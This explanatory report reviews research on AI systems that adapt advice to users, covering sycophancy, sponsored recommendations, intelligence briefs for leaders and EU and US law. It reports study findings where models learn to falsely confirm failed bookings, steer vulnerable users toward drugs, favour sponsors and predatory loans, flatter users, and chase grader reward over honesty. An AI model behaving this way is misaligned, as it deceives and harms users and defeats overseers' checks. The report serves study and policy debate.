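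This result is weaker than it first appeared. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examined the code and found that the scoring model never saw the passages. The model being trained saw such short extracts that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. It therefore could not learn to answer correctly and could improve its score only by making its answers sound more convincing.

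Chandna and colleagues re-ran one setting with the full passages and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and the original extracts, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the score rose. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or re-run the programming task. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in practice.

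The incentive may be stronger when the ratings come from users, because the model can learn about the person who will rate it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained small models on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A booking assistant learned to say that a failed booking had succeeded. A therapy chatbot learned to encourage drug use, violence and theft when users wanted encouragement.

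The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and gave them such encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Training favoured this adaptation because treating the two groups differently produces the highest total rating. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity found no difference between this model and the original. Language models played all the users, so the experiment shows how training on such ratings would affect a model, but not how many real people would give them.

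### Agreement and its effects on users

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users, flatter them or avoid challenging them when an independent judgement would be more useful. Real users reward it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who got sycophantic replies about personal conflicts rated the replies as better, trusted the AI more and were more likely to say they would use it again. They also felt more in the right (by 1.08 points on the rating scale) and were less willing to repair the relationship (by 0.53 points).

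*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer. Another test described the same conflict from each person's point of view and checked whether the AI cleared both people of blame.

| Instructions to the AI | Correct after the user pushed back | Cleared both sides |
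|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| None | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Be supportive, criticise gently | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Put agreement before accuracy | 8.7% | 62.7% |

The last column shows adaptation that goes beyond presentation. If two flatmates each ask the most agreeable version about their quarrel, it will often tell both that they did nothing wrong.

Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions with one of the versions. On five-point scales, the accurate version scored 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the version without special instructions. Participants also found the accurate version less respectful. In a separate study, 198 people each revised emails with feedback from one of the versions, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ detectably between versions. A developer choosing by ratings would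 therefore reject the accurate version, and the writing task showed no sign that users would benefit from that choice.

The two deliberately agreeable versions did not get significantly better ratings than the ordinary one, so approval may not keep rising as an AI becomes more sycophantic. The instructions also changed the AI's tone, so people may have disliked how the accurate version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. If so, a more tactful version might be both accurate and popular.

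Telling users about the problem may not protect them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three kinds of label with no label and found that the labels changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them.

### When a sponsor pays for the advice

Advertising gives chatbot companies a direct interest in what users buy. ChatGPT's free and low-cost tiers now carry ads (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*). An analysis of 50,000 prompts found ads on 25% to 30% of commercial queries (Kitson, 2026, *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*). OpenAI has also begun to allow some ads about health and finance (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*).

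The evidence that an AI system's advice can favour a sponsor comes from experiments, not from the presence of ads beside its answers. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 language models to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. The instructions encouraged the models to favour sponsors but did not require them to. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

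Many models also adapted their advice to the user's apparent wealth. On average they recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of privileged users and 49% of disadvantaged ones (74% and 27% for Gemini 3 Pro), though the wealthier users had not asked to pay more. Poorer users also received harmful advice, with GPT-5.1 recommending sponsored predatory loans in 71% of relevant trials.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study on 12 models, ten of them new to the test, and found similar results. It also found a simple defence. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the ten new models' rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. The table puts the two prices side by side, much like the table of fees in the savings app, but it helps only if the user thinks to ask for it.

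Neither study included real customers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular readers chose an e-book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". Some participants used a search page, and the others talked to one of five leading language models.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting promoted books |
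|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, AI told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, AI told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

If people had chosen at random, about 20% would have picked a sponsored book. Moving from search to chat made little difference by itself, but giving the AI a sales objective more than doubled the share of people who picked one. The labels did not significantly change what people chose.

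The AI's main method was selective emphasis. It wrote about 67 more words on each sponsored book than on each unsponsored one, and connected sponsored books to the reader's tastes far more often. It also attached caveats to the unsponsored books. Readers chose sponsored books more often in conversations where the AI played down the alternatives or personalised its pitch, but the AI chose these tactics itself, so the link may not be causal.

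The experiment provides less evidence that people were worse off. When offered $1 instead of their book, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so these books were on average as good as the others. Real sponsors may pay most to promote products that would not sell on their merits. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) points out that in all of these studies, the product a model selects is not a measure of how much the user benefits from it.

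### How a system can learn to manipulate without anyone intending it

In the book experiment, the researchers told the AI to sell. A company can get a similar result without such an instruction by testing several versions of a message and keeping the one that leads to the most bookings. *TourMart* (2026), a study of AI travel agents, points out that such a test can't distinguish a message that helps travellers find a better match from one that steers them to a worse option with a higher commission. Both produce more bookings, so the company may adopt the second while believing it has improved its service.

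When a model is trained on ratings, it produces varied replies, users rate them, and the training makes replies like the highly rated ones more common. No one has to ask why users liked a reply. If some replies get high ratings because they are clear and others because they exploit a user's loneliness, training reinforces both.

Suppose that 2% of users are vulnerable, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. Suppose also, using invented rates, that honest replies get a thumbs-up from 70% of ordinary users and 30% of vulnerable ones, while harmful encouragement gets one from 20% of ordinary users and 90% of vulnerable ones. If everyone gets honest replies, 69.2% of users give a thumbs-up. If everyone gets harmful encouragement, 21.4% do. If ordinary users get honest replies and vulnerable users get harmful encouragement, 70.4% do, so training favours this third policy. The developer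 sees satisfaction rise by about one percentage point, which looks like a small improvement.

An assistant that remembers its users makes such targeting easier, because it has more information for telling the two groups apart. If it also learns users' preferences from choices it has influenced, those choices may look like evidence that the vulnerable users wanted the encouragement.

### Whether developers can penalise manipulation

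Developers also control the penalties. They can add examples of good behaviour to the training data, discard conversations in which the model manipulates someone, and instruct the finished model to put users first.

In Naveed and Fain's tests, instructions alone made the AI much more accurate under pressure. But the more accurate version got lower ratings, so a developer who adds such an instruction and then keeps training on approval may undo its effect. The large differences between models in the flight experiment also suggest that developers' choices matter, though Wu and colleagues did not identify which ones.

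Penalties during training have had mixed results. Even when Williams and colleagues made safety examples up to 75% of the training data, the therapy chatbot's harmful behaviour hardly declined. Its scores on safety tests did improve, which could lead a developer to think the problem was solved. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of their trips instead.

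A model may also learn to pursue the score itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the automated grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

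Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. With a late version of o3, the copy that thought the grader rewarded finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that thought the grader rewarded honesty. With an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. More training had made the model more responsive to what it believed the grader rewarded, even when it believed OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite.

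Højmark and colleagues explain why penalties may not remove this tendency. A model whose goal is to help and a model whose goal is a high score behave identically whenever the grader rewards helping, so there is nothing to penalise. If the developer penalises the second model for misbehaving, it may learn only that graders check for that behaviour. The experiment covered coding tasks, and no one has shown that the same thing happens when models advise people.

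Changing the objective may work better than adding penalties to a bad one. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for correctness instead of predicted approval, it became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when it was wrong. But rewarding correctness requires known answers, which many personal decisions don't have.

Penalties require someone to recognise the manipulation. A false booking confirmation is easy to identify once the traveller reaches the airport. The assistant that replaced the one that gave false confirmations asked, "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?", which is much harder to object to. A reviewer who saw only the conversation would not know that the assistant was hiding a failed booking.

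## Briefing government leaders and military commanders

Advisers to a head of government face some of the same pressure as an AI trained on approval, because a leader who dislikes their advice can stop listening. The President's Daily Brief, a secret intelligence summary for the US president and a few officials the president chooses, is a well-documented example of advice given under this pressure. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) produced it for decades, and a staff under the Director of National Intelligence now manages it.

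### Fitting a brief to one reader

Harry Truman and Dwight Eisenhower received daily summaries, but nobody tailored them to either president, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The US President's daily dose of intelligence*. In June 1961 an aide to John F. Kennedy asked for one short, jargon-free document that the president could carry in his pocket. The table draws on the CIA's *The President's Daily Brief* (2015), its 2016 sequel of the same title on Nixon and Ford, and Helgerson's account of the 2016 transition in *Getting to Know the President*.

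| President | Form of the brief | How the president used it |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | Small booklet; the first had 14 items, most no longer than two sentences | Sent back praise and complaints, including an objection to the word "boondocks" |
| Johnson | Short comments, then one or two one-page articles | Wanted it in the late afternoon and often read it in bed |
| Nixon | Usually ten pages or more, on the legal-size paper he preferred | The CIA's director was never sure how often he looked at it |
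| Ford | Often close to 20 pages; a CIA officer attended until November 1975 | Read it with the officer each morning and asked questions |
| Obama | Tablet from 2014, with links and video | Asked for the tablet himself |
| Trump, before his first term | Printed copy, with a spoken briefing at least once a week | Read little, but discussed the main points and liked maps and satellite images |

A brief written for one leader can be unsuitable for another. In late 1968 the CIA sent President Johnson's brief to President-elect Nixon's team. Henry Kissinger, the incoming national security adviser, complained that the prose was elliptical and the topics too random for a newcomer. The CIA then produced a short version for Johnson and a longer one with the same substance for Nixon.

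Access to the president mattered more than the format of the brief. Nixon read none of his briefs in the first month because his secretary had been stockpiling them in unopened envelopes. Kissinger then controlled what reached Nixon. Kissinger proposed getting each brief the evening before, which would give him time to add comments but make the brief 12 hours older. By contrast, the CIA officer who briefed Ford could take questions in person and pass them to headquarters immediately. The officer took the document away afterwards, so the CIA was willing to include material from its most protected sources.

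The CIA chose briefing topics partly by what it inferred about the president's interests and partly by what its staff thought the president should know, and the two can conflict. CIA director John McCone briefed President Johnson in person but lost that access after they disagreed about Vietnam.

These histories record what presidents liked and read, but they don't compare the decisions that followed, and all three are CIA publications. They are better evidence that tailoring can win a reader's attention than that it improves policy.

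### What changes when an AI system selects the material

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Alan Turing Institute, reports an interviewee's suggestion that a future system might choose and summarise intelligence to suit each reader's interests. Such a system could learn quickly from what a reader opens, but selecting items by predicted interest would tend to leave out events that seem obscure. Trump's briefer, Ted Gistaro, told him that the intelligence agencies had to explain why such events could matter to the US.

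An AI system could also write a different brief for every minister and general. The two versions in 1968 had the same substance, but if the system selected different information for each reader, people could arrive at a meeting with different facts and not know it.

If an AI produced the brief, fewer people would know what it left out. CIA editors chose among articles that analysts had submitted, and senior staff reviewed the draft. When an AI reduces thousands of reports to one page, it may be that nobody has read the material it left out. Hughes and colleagues warn that a system tuned to familiar patterns may keep searching the same information and ignore everything else.

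No published experiment seems to have compared the decisions of leaders or commanders who got an AI-adapted brief with those of people who got a standard one. The closest evidence comes from studies of how officials react to AI-based intelligence and how chatbots respond to the kinds of questions officials ask.

### How much technical detail senior readers need

The Turing Institute study was commissioned by GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for the British government. Between June 2023 and January 2024, Hughes and colleagues interviewed or held focus groups with 30 analysts and officials. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to an invented threat to an election, using made-up results from an AI classifier.

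The officials questioned the AI-based intelligence much more closely than they usually question other sources. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why, and they wanted confirmation from sources they could interpret. A minority asked how the developers had trained and tested the system. This minority led the conversation, which partly shut out the others. One participant admitted knowing too little about AI to feel able to decide.

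Hughes and colleagues recommend a layered brief, in which everyone gets an assessment in plain language and can ask for the technical details, perhaps as an annex. They also suggest short, optional expert briefings before important meetings. A layered brief lets readers choose their level of detail and shows them that more is available, so the system doesn't have to predict what suits them.

One proposal is to simplify information about uncertainty in stages. An analyst starts with several technical measures, such as error rates and the origin of the training data, and reduces them to how accurate the model is and how consistent it has been. The analyst then combines these two measures into one confidence rating. This rating helps determine the wording of the final assessment, which uses a standard British vocabulary for probability.

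This is a form of coarsening, and it can hide important differences between classifiers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 social media accounts belong to a foreign campaign. One classifier flags 20 accounts, all correctly, and misses the other 80. Another flags 180, including all 100 that belong to the campaign. Both make 80 mistakes, so both are 92% accurate, and with similar track records they could get the same rating. But only 56% of the second classifier's flags are correct, compared with all of the first's. A minister about to accuse a foreign government needs to know which classifier flagged the accounts. The analyst still has the detailed measures, so the scheme can work if the analyst uses them when wording the assessment.

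The exercise was too small and artificial to show whether layering improves decisions. It had no comparison group and measured participants' confidence, not whether they were right. Participants may also have been more cautious because researchers were watching. Hughes and colleagues also expected officials to demand less assurance as AI became familiar.

### Practice since 2024

Governments have since adopted AI quickly. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* reports that Redbox, a British government chatbot, had over 6,000 users in summer 2025. It could summarise documents and format its answer as a note for the Cabinet. By October the government was winding it down as commercial tools replaced it. The Cabinet Office is moving to Google's Gemini, and the Ministry of Justice arranged ChatGPT access for 2,500 staff. These are general office tools. It is harder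 to establish how much the British intelligence bodies use AI, which Hughes and colleagues could not discuss in an unclassified report.

CIA director John Ratcliffe has said that the agency can't wait for a risk-free approach and has "to be aggressive" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*).

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an AI-based report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning a response. The account relies on unnamed sources, and the report wasn't adapted to its reader. But the case suggests that officers don't always treat AI-based intelligence as warily as the officials in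 the Turing exercise did.

### Automation bias

National security researchers usually call over-reliance automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output too readily. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it in 9,000 adults in nine countries, who identified aircraft with or without advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most.

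If officials follow the same pattern, the introductory AI briefings that Hughes and colleagues recommend could turn excessive caution into excessive trust. But the experiment compared people who already differed in knowledge, so it can't show what effect training would have. Its participants were members of the public, and officials now use far more capable AI systems than those available when the experiment was run.

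Automation bias also includes errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because they assume the system would have raised it. The usual measure of over-reliance doesn't detect these errors, because a reader can't accept or reject a warning that the brief left out.

### Chatbots that fit the evidence to the reader

AlgorithmWatch, which monitors the social effects of algorithms, is concerned about omissions of this kind. It set out to study people who write laws or influence policy, but most of its evidence is about ministers and officials, because transparency rules often give less access to information about politicians outside government.

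There is little evidence even about how ministers use chatbots. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often uses them for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. He said he asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, reflects, and repeats this four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. In Britain, New Scientist obtained seven questions that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT, but the government rejected broader requests as "vexatious".

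AlgorithmWatch wrote prompts that officials might use. Some official guidance advises staff to tell the chatbot who an answer is for, so several prompts named a politician. In one test, a chatbot answered two emails asking which position on AI regulation the evidence most strongly supports. Both emails requested an evidence-based answer that acknowledged uncertainties. The reply to the office of Saskia Esken, of the centre-left SPD, favoured strong regulation, while the reply to the office of Friedrich Merz, of the centre-right CDU, favoured caution about regulation, both with medium confidence.

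The emails also expressed opposite worries, one about dominant companies and the other about the burden of regulation, and these may have caused the reversal rather than the names. Other tests produced no such reversal, and AlgorithmWatch did not try to measure how often it happens. Still, the chatbot changed its conclusion about the evidence, not just how it presented that evidence. Each reply might contain only true statements, so someone would have to compare the two replies, rather than fact-check each one, to find the problem.

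In another test, a chatbot rated the same argument for nuclear power 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to a university economics institute, and 0.58 when the prompt attributed it to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which usually opposes nuclear power. The chatbot called the second attribution implausible. An implausible attribution might be a reason to check the source, but it doesn't make the argument weaker. Many people would instead find an argument more convincing when it comes from a former opponent.

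If many officials put similar questions to similar chatbots, they may get matching answers for that reason alone. A minister who hears the same conclusion from three departments could mistake the agreement for independent confirmation, as the doctor does in Amin and colleagues' X-ray example.

### Tools to widen a leader's view

AI could also show leaders things they would otherwise miss. Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* argues that such tools would give people a more accurate picture of their situation, help them decide in their own interests, and help humanity prepare for more advanced AI. It outlines three:

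- forecasts on request, as good as those of people with exceptional records of prediction
- scenario planning on request, in which a user explores the likely consequences of different actions
- automated analysis of public information, which would give everyone professional-grade political analysis and expose self-serving behaviour

In a comment on the article, a reader with experience in scenario planning objected to the second proposal, arguing that the main value of these exercises often comes from getting the right people into a room to think about the future. If an AI did the thinking, leaders might lose the ability to imagine possible futures, and future generations might feel less real to them. The range of options could also shrink, because people with relevant unwritten knowledge would no longer contribute. They would hear only, "The computer has handled it, these are the 4 options".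 The reader also feared that the foresight training senior British civil servants often receive would come to look like an unnecessary expense, but did not consider any of these problems fatal.

Neither side offers experimental evidence. The studies of students and programmers make the worry about lost skill plausible, but none tested foresight. The worry about options is greater for a system that adapts to its user, because it may learn to offer the four futures a leader already finds believable.

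The AI's effect may depend a lot on when leaders see its suggestions. Participants in the Turing study proposed using AI to challenge assessments and offer alternative viewpoints. If a group writes its own scenarios first and then asks the AI what it missed, the AI can add options without replacing the discussion. The forecasting tool would be easier to evaluate, because researchers can score a forecast once they know whether the event happened.

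### Why improvement is hard to show

Briefing formats are hard to test on leaders because there are few of them and they have little time. Suppose a better brief raised the share of officials who make the right choice in an exercise from 50% to 75%, which would be a very large effect. With one decision per person, researchers would need about 58 officials in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The Turing exercise had 16 in total. Comparing presidents doesn't show which format works better, because their advisers and crises differ too.

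Outcomes are also difficult to interpret. If a warning leads a government to prevent an attack, the warning may later look like a false alarm. Even when an estimate is clearly wrong, it may be hard to tell whether its presentation affected the decision. On 28 March 1975, a six-page annex to President Ford's brief estimated that Saigon would probably fall by early 1976. The city fell about a month later, on 30 April, but nobody can tell whether a shorter or differently worded annex would have changed what Ford did.

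Secrecy delays even this kind of check, since the CIA did not release Ford's briefs until 2016. But the released collection contains more than 4,000 documents from 1961 to 1977, and historians know the outcomes of many of the events they cover. Researchers could disguise the names and dates, give one group of officials standard briefs and another group adapted briefs on many short cases, and count how often each group noticed an important warning outside its usual interests.

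## Safeguards and legal rules

Someone who sees only one version of a display can't tell what another version would have shown them. Designers can disclose that a system tailored its advice, show people an alternative, or keep a record for someone else to inspect. Researchers have tested disclosure the most, with discouraging results.

### Telling people that advice is tailored

A label can correct the belief that everyone gets the same answer, but it doesn't show what the tailoring changed. Rahman and colleagues describe three earlier experiments with labels or warnings. Matz and colleagues told people that a language model had written a message and tailored it to their personality, and the message still persuaded them. Gallegos and colleagues labelled policy messages as AI-written, but this did not reduce the messages' influence, even on people who believed the label. Williams-Ceci and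 colleagues warned people that an AI writing assistant was biased, but the assistant still affected their attitudes.

Participants in the stock-ranking experiment noticed the context-based personalisation without a label, but their rankings still shifted. Labels on sponsored e-books helped readers spot the promoted titles but did not significantly change which books they chose.

A good argument about someone's retirement date should still convince them after they learn why the AI chose it, so continued influence doesn't always mean that a label has failed. A "personalised" label is inadequate when the system has an aim the person would object to, because it doesn't reveal that aim.

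Rahman and colleagues therefore propose a more specific notice that would stay on screen and list the outcome the AI is promoting, whose objective that outcome serves, which personal facts the AI used, and which arguments it stressed because of them. In the savings app with two funds, the notice could disclose that the owner earns $60 if the customer picks fund B and $10 if they pick fund A, and that the pitch mentions a home because the customer had saved that as a goal. Nobody seems to have tested such a notice on tailored advice. The notice also works only if the company knows what outcome its AI is promoting. A company whose chatbot has learned from ratings to encourage vulnerable users may not know there is anything to disclose.

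### Comparison views and control over personal facts

Rahman and colleagues recommend showing an untailored version beside the tailored one, so that people can see what the system left out or played down. They did not test this comparison view. The closest evidence comes from the flight-booking simulations, which had no human customers. In those simulations, asking for a neutral table first almost eliminated sponsored recommendations.

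The main difficulty is deciding what counts as untailored. A company could write a dull or incomplete "neutral" version that makes the tailored one look better. A fixed format, such as a table that must include fees, would be harder to abuse. People may also skip the comparison, especially if they already trust the AI.

Rahman and colleagues also suggest preparing users before the advice begins. The system could show how the same evidence supports different rankings, then ask users what evidence would change their minds. But a system trying to persuade users could use their initial positions to estimate how far it could move them. A designer could reduce this risk by keeping the answers away from the model that writes the advice.

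Users could also inspect, correct or remove the personal facts that a system uses. Removing a fact they consider private or irrelevant would stop the system from citing it, but the system could still infer it from other information, such as income from a person's job and spending. Removing a relevant fact, such as a planned house move, can also make advice worse. Users have little evidence about which facts matter, because the stock experiment supplied income, household, values and other facts together and can't separate their effects.

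### Logs and tests of decisions

If everyone sees a different display, an inspector needs a record of what each person saw. The inspector can then check afterwards whether, for example, customers with similar finances got the same information about fees, but the record can't protect someone while they are deciding.

A log of only the displayed text would often not reveal manipulation, because an honest adviser and a manipulative one can use the same words. A better log would also record the displays the system rejected and the effect it predicted for each option. Suppose the savings app predicted that 85% of similar customers would choose the cheaper fund after seeing the table of fees and 20% would after seeing the pitch, and then showed the pitch. A record of this would be strong evidence of what the system was optimising. Such a log would be sensitive, because it would also record which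 arguments work on whom, and it would be less informative for a chatbot that writes one reply without scoring alternatives.

Companies can look for harmful influence before releasing a system by measuring people's decisions as well as their ratings of the system. Rahman and colleagues recommend recording people's initial judgement, how far they move towards the AI's recommendation, and what they do afterwards. They cite a study by Takayanagi and colleagues in which users felt more emotional trust in the financial adviser that gave worse advice, so a company choosing by trust would have picked the worse adviser. Google DeepMind already runs tests of this kind. Akbulut and colleagues note that the company included some of their manipulation results in Gemini 3's model card, a published safety summary.

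Testing for only one session can miss influence that builds up slowly. Rahman and colleagues recommend testing the content of arguments for immediate effects and testing conversational style over many sessions, partly because training models to be warmer has made them more sycophantic and less accurate.

### Independent advisers and warning tools

A separate tool could check advice on the user's behalf. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, proposes tools that track how reliable sources are and highlight manipulative rhetoric. It also proposes personal assistants, called "angels-on-the-shoulder", that help people act in line with their long-term values. No experiments have yet shown whether these designs improve decisions.

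A tool that flags rhetoric could catch false urgency or appeals to guilt, but it would probably miss a calm, accurate argument that leaves out relevant facts, such as fees. In the DeepMind studies, using manipulative cues more often did not reliably make the AI more persuasive, so removing those cues might not make it much less persuasive.

A personal adviser could detect the missing fees if it looked up both funds itself. But to assess whether a purchase fits someone's long-term values, it would need much of the same information that makes a tailored sales pitch effective. It would also need funding that doesn't depend on what the user buys. Even then, an adviser built on the same language model as the sales assistant might miss the same problems.

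In comments on Forethought's newsletter, a reader said that much depends on whether people trust the models underlying these tools not to be subtly biased. The reply proposed "epistemic virtue evals", which would test models for faults such as bias and sycophancy. The reader welcomed such tests but worried that even if the tools were perfectly fair, half the public would still see them as biased to the left and half to the right. The reader suggested building a separate language model with fully public training data. Public data would let outsiders inspect how a developer built the model, but they would still need tests to find out how it affects people.

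### Which EU rules apply now

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. This regulation took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. The new dates in the table come from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

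| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Article 5: ban on harmful manipulation | Applies since February 2025 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | Apply since August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 14: human oversight of stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14: human oversight of high-risk systems built into regulated products | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
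| Digital Fairness Act | Proposed on 11 November 2026 |

### The ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if further conditions are met. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains these conditions using guidelines that the European Commission published in February 2025. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to the person, someone else or a group. Physical, psychological and financial harm all count.

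A company can break this rule without intending to manipulate anyone. A therapy chatbot that learned from ratings to encourage drug use, for example, could fall under the ban even though nobody asked for that behaviour. The company has a defence if the effect was incidental and it took appropriate precautions.

Article 5 separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm results or is likely. The guidelines cite an algorithm that targets people in low-income postcodes with predatory financial products. Loneliness is not on the list, so a system that exploited it would have to come under the general ban on manipulation.

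Ordinary tailored advice is usually lawful. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists personalised recommendations based on transparent algorithms as an example of lawful persuasion. An emotional appeal can also be lawful if the system is open about what it is doing and gives accurate information.

The harm condition leaves a large gap. Li and Yin's benign explanations counted as manipulation under all three philosophical accounts, but they improved decisions on average, so Article 5 probably would not ban them. The savings app's more expensive fund costs each customer an extra $80 a year, which may be too little to count as significant harm. Across 100,000 customers, the loss would be $8 million a year. The guidelines treat scale and cumulative effects as relevant, but it is unclear whether many small losses would meet the condition.

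National authorities enforce Article 5 and can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of annual worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. No authority seems to have announced a fine for AI manipulation. The July amendments added a ban on sexual images of people made without their consent, which took effect on 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The amendments did not lower the harm threshold for manipulation.

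### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. For the most capable models, the code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must assess, alongside mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Harmful manipulation includes persuasion, deception and personalised targeting aimed at large populations or at high-stakes decision makers, who could include ministers and commanders who receive AI-written briefs.

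Since August, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

These rules apply to the model's developer, but the manipulation may start with a company that builds a product on the model. In the e-book experiment, the share of readers who chose sponsored books more than doubled when the model was instructed to persuade them. A developer could test the model carefully without ever seeing a shop's instructions. The code can still help if developers test how models respond to such instructions and train them to refuse the harmful ones.

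### Consumer law in Europe and the United States

EU consumer law already bans misleading and aggressive selling, whether or not it uses AI. Regulators only have to prove that a practice was likely to influence an average consumer, not that it changed anyone's behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that this test is hard to apply to a message written for one person.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would replace the main EU directive on unfair selling. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would ban online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Unlike the AI Act's ban, it would not require significant harm, so it could cover the savings app's pitch. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for widespread violations.

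The proposal's specific limits on personalisation are narrower. Companies could not target ads by profiling people they know with reasonable certainty to be children, or by using sensitive data such as health records. The proposal would ban harmful personalised prices only for consumers the company knows with reasonable certainty to be children or vulnerable. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised ads that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on personalised ads does not include it.

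*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) argues that the proposed Digital Fairness Act still leaves too much responsibility with users. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the Act would protect people well enough from AI agents and personalised prices. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after the law entered into force.

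The United States has no federal law on personalised AI advice, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Hiding a commission that would matter to a reasonable customer could be deceptive. To be unfair, a practice must cause substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Under the agency's long-standing policy, a small harm to many people can count as substantial, a point the EU guidelines leave unclear.

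The Securities and Exchange Commission proposed a more direct rule in 2023. It would have required brokers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in technology that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. The agency withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

Some state laws cover narrower cases. Texas bans developing or operating AI systems with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. A 2025 Utah law stops mental-health chatbots from choosing or customising most ads based on what people tell them. It directly restricts adapting a message to its reader, but only in one kind of product.

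### A lender's display tuned to each officer

Suppose a European bank uses AI to score people who apply for personal loans. The bank shows each loan officer only whether a score is above a threshold, and chooses the threshold predicted to make that officer most accurate. One officer sees "above 30%" and another sees "above 70%".

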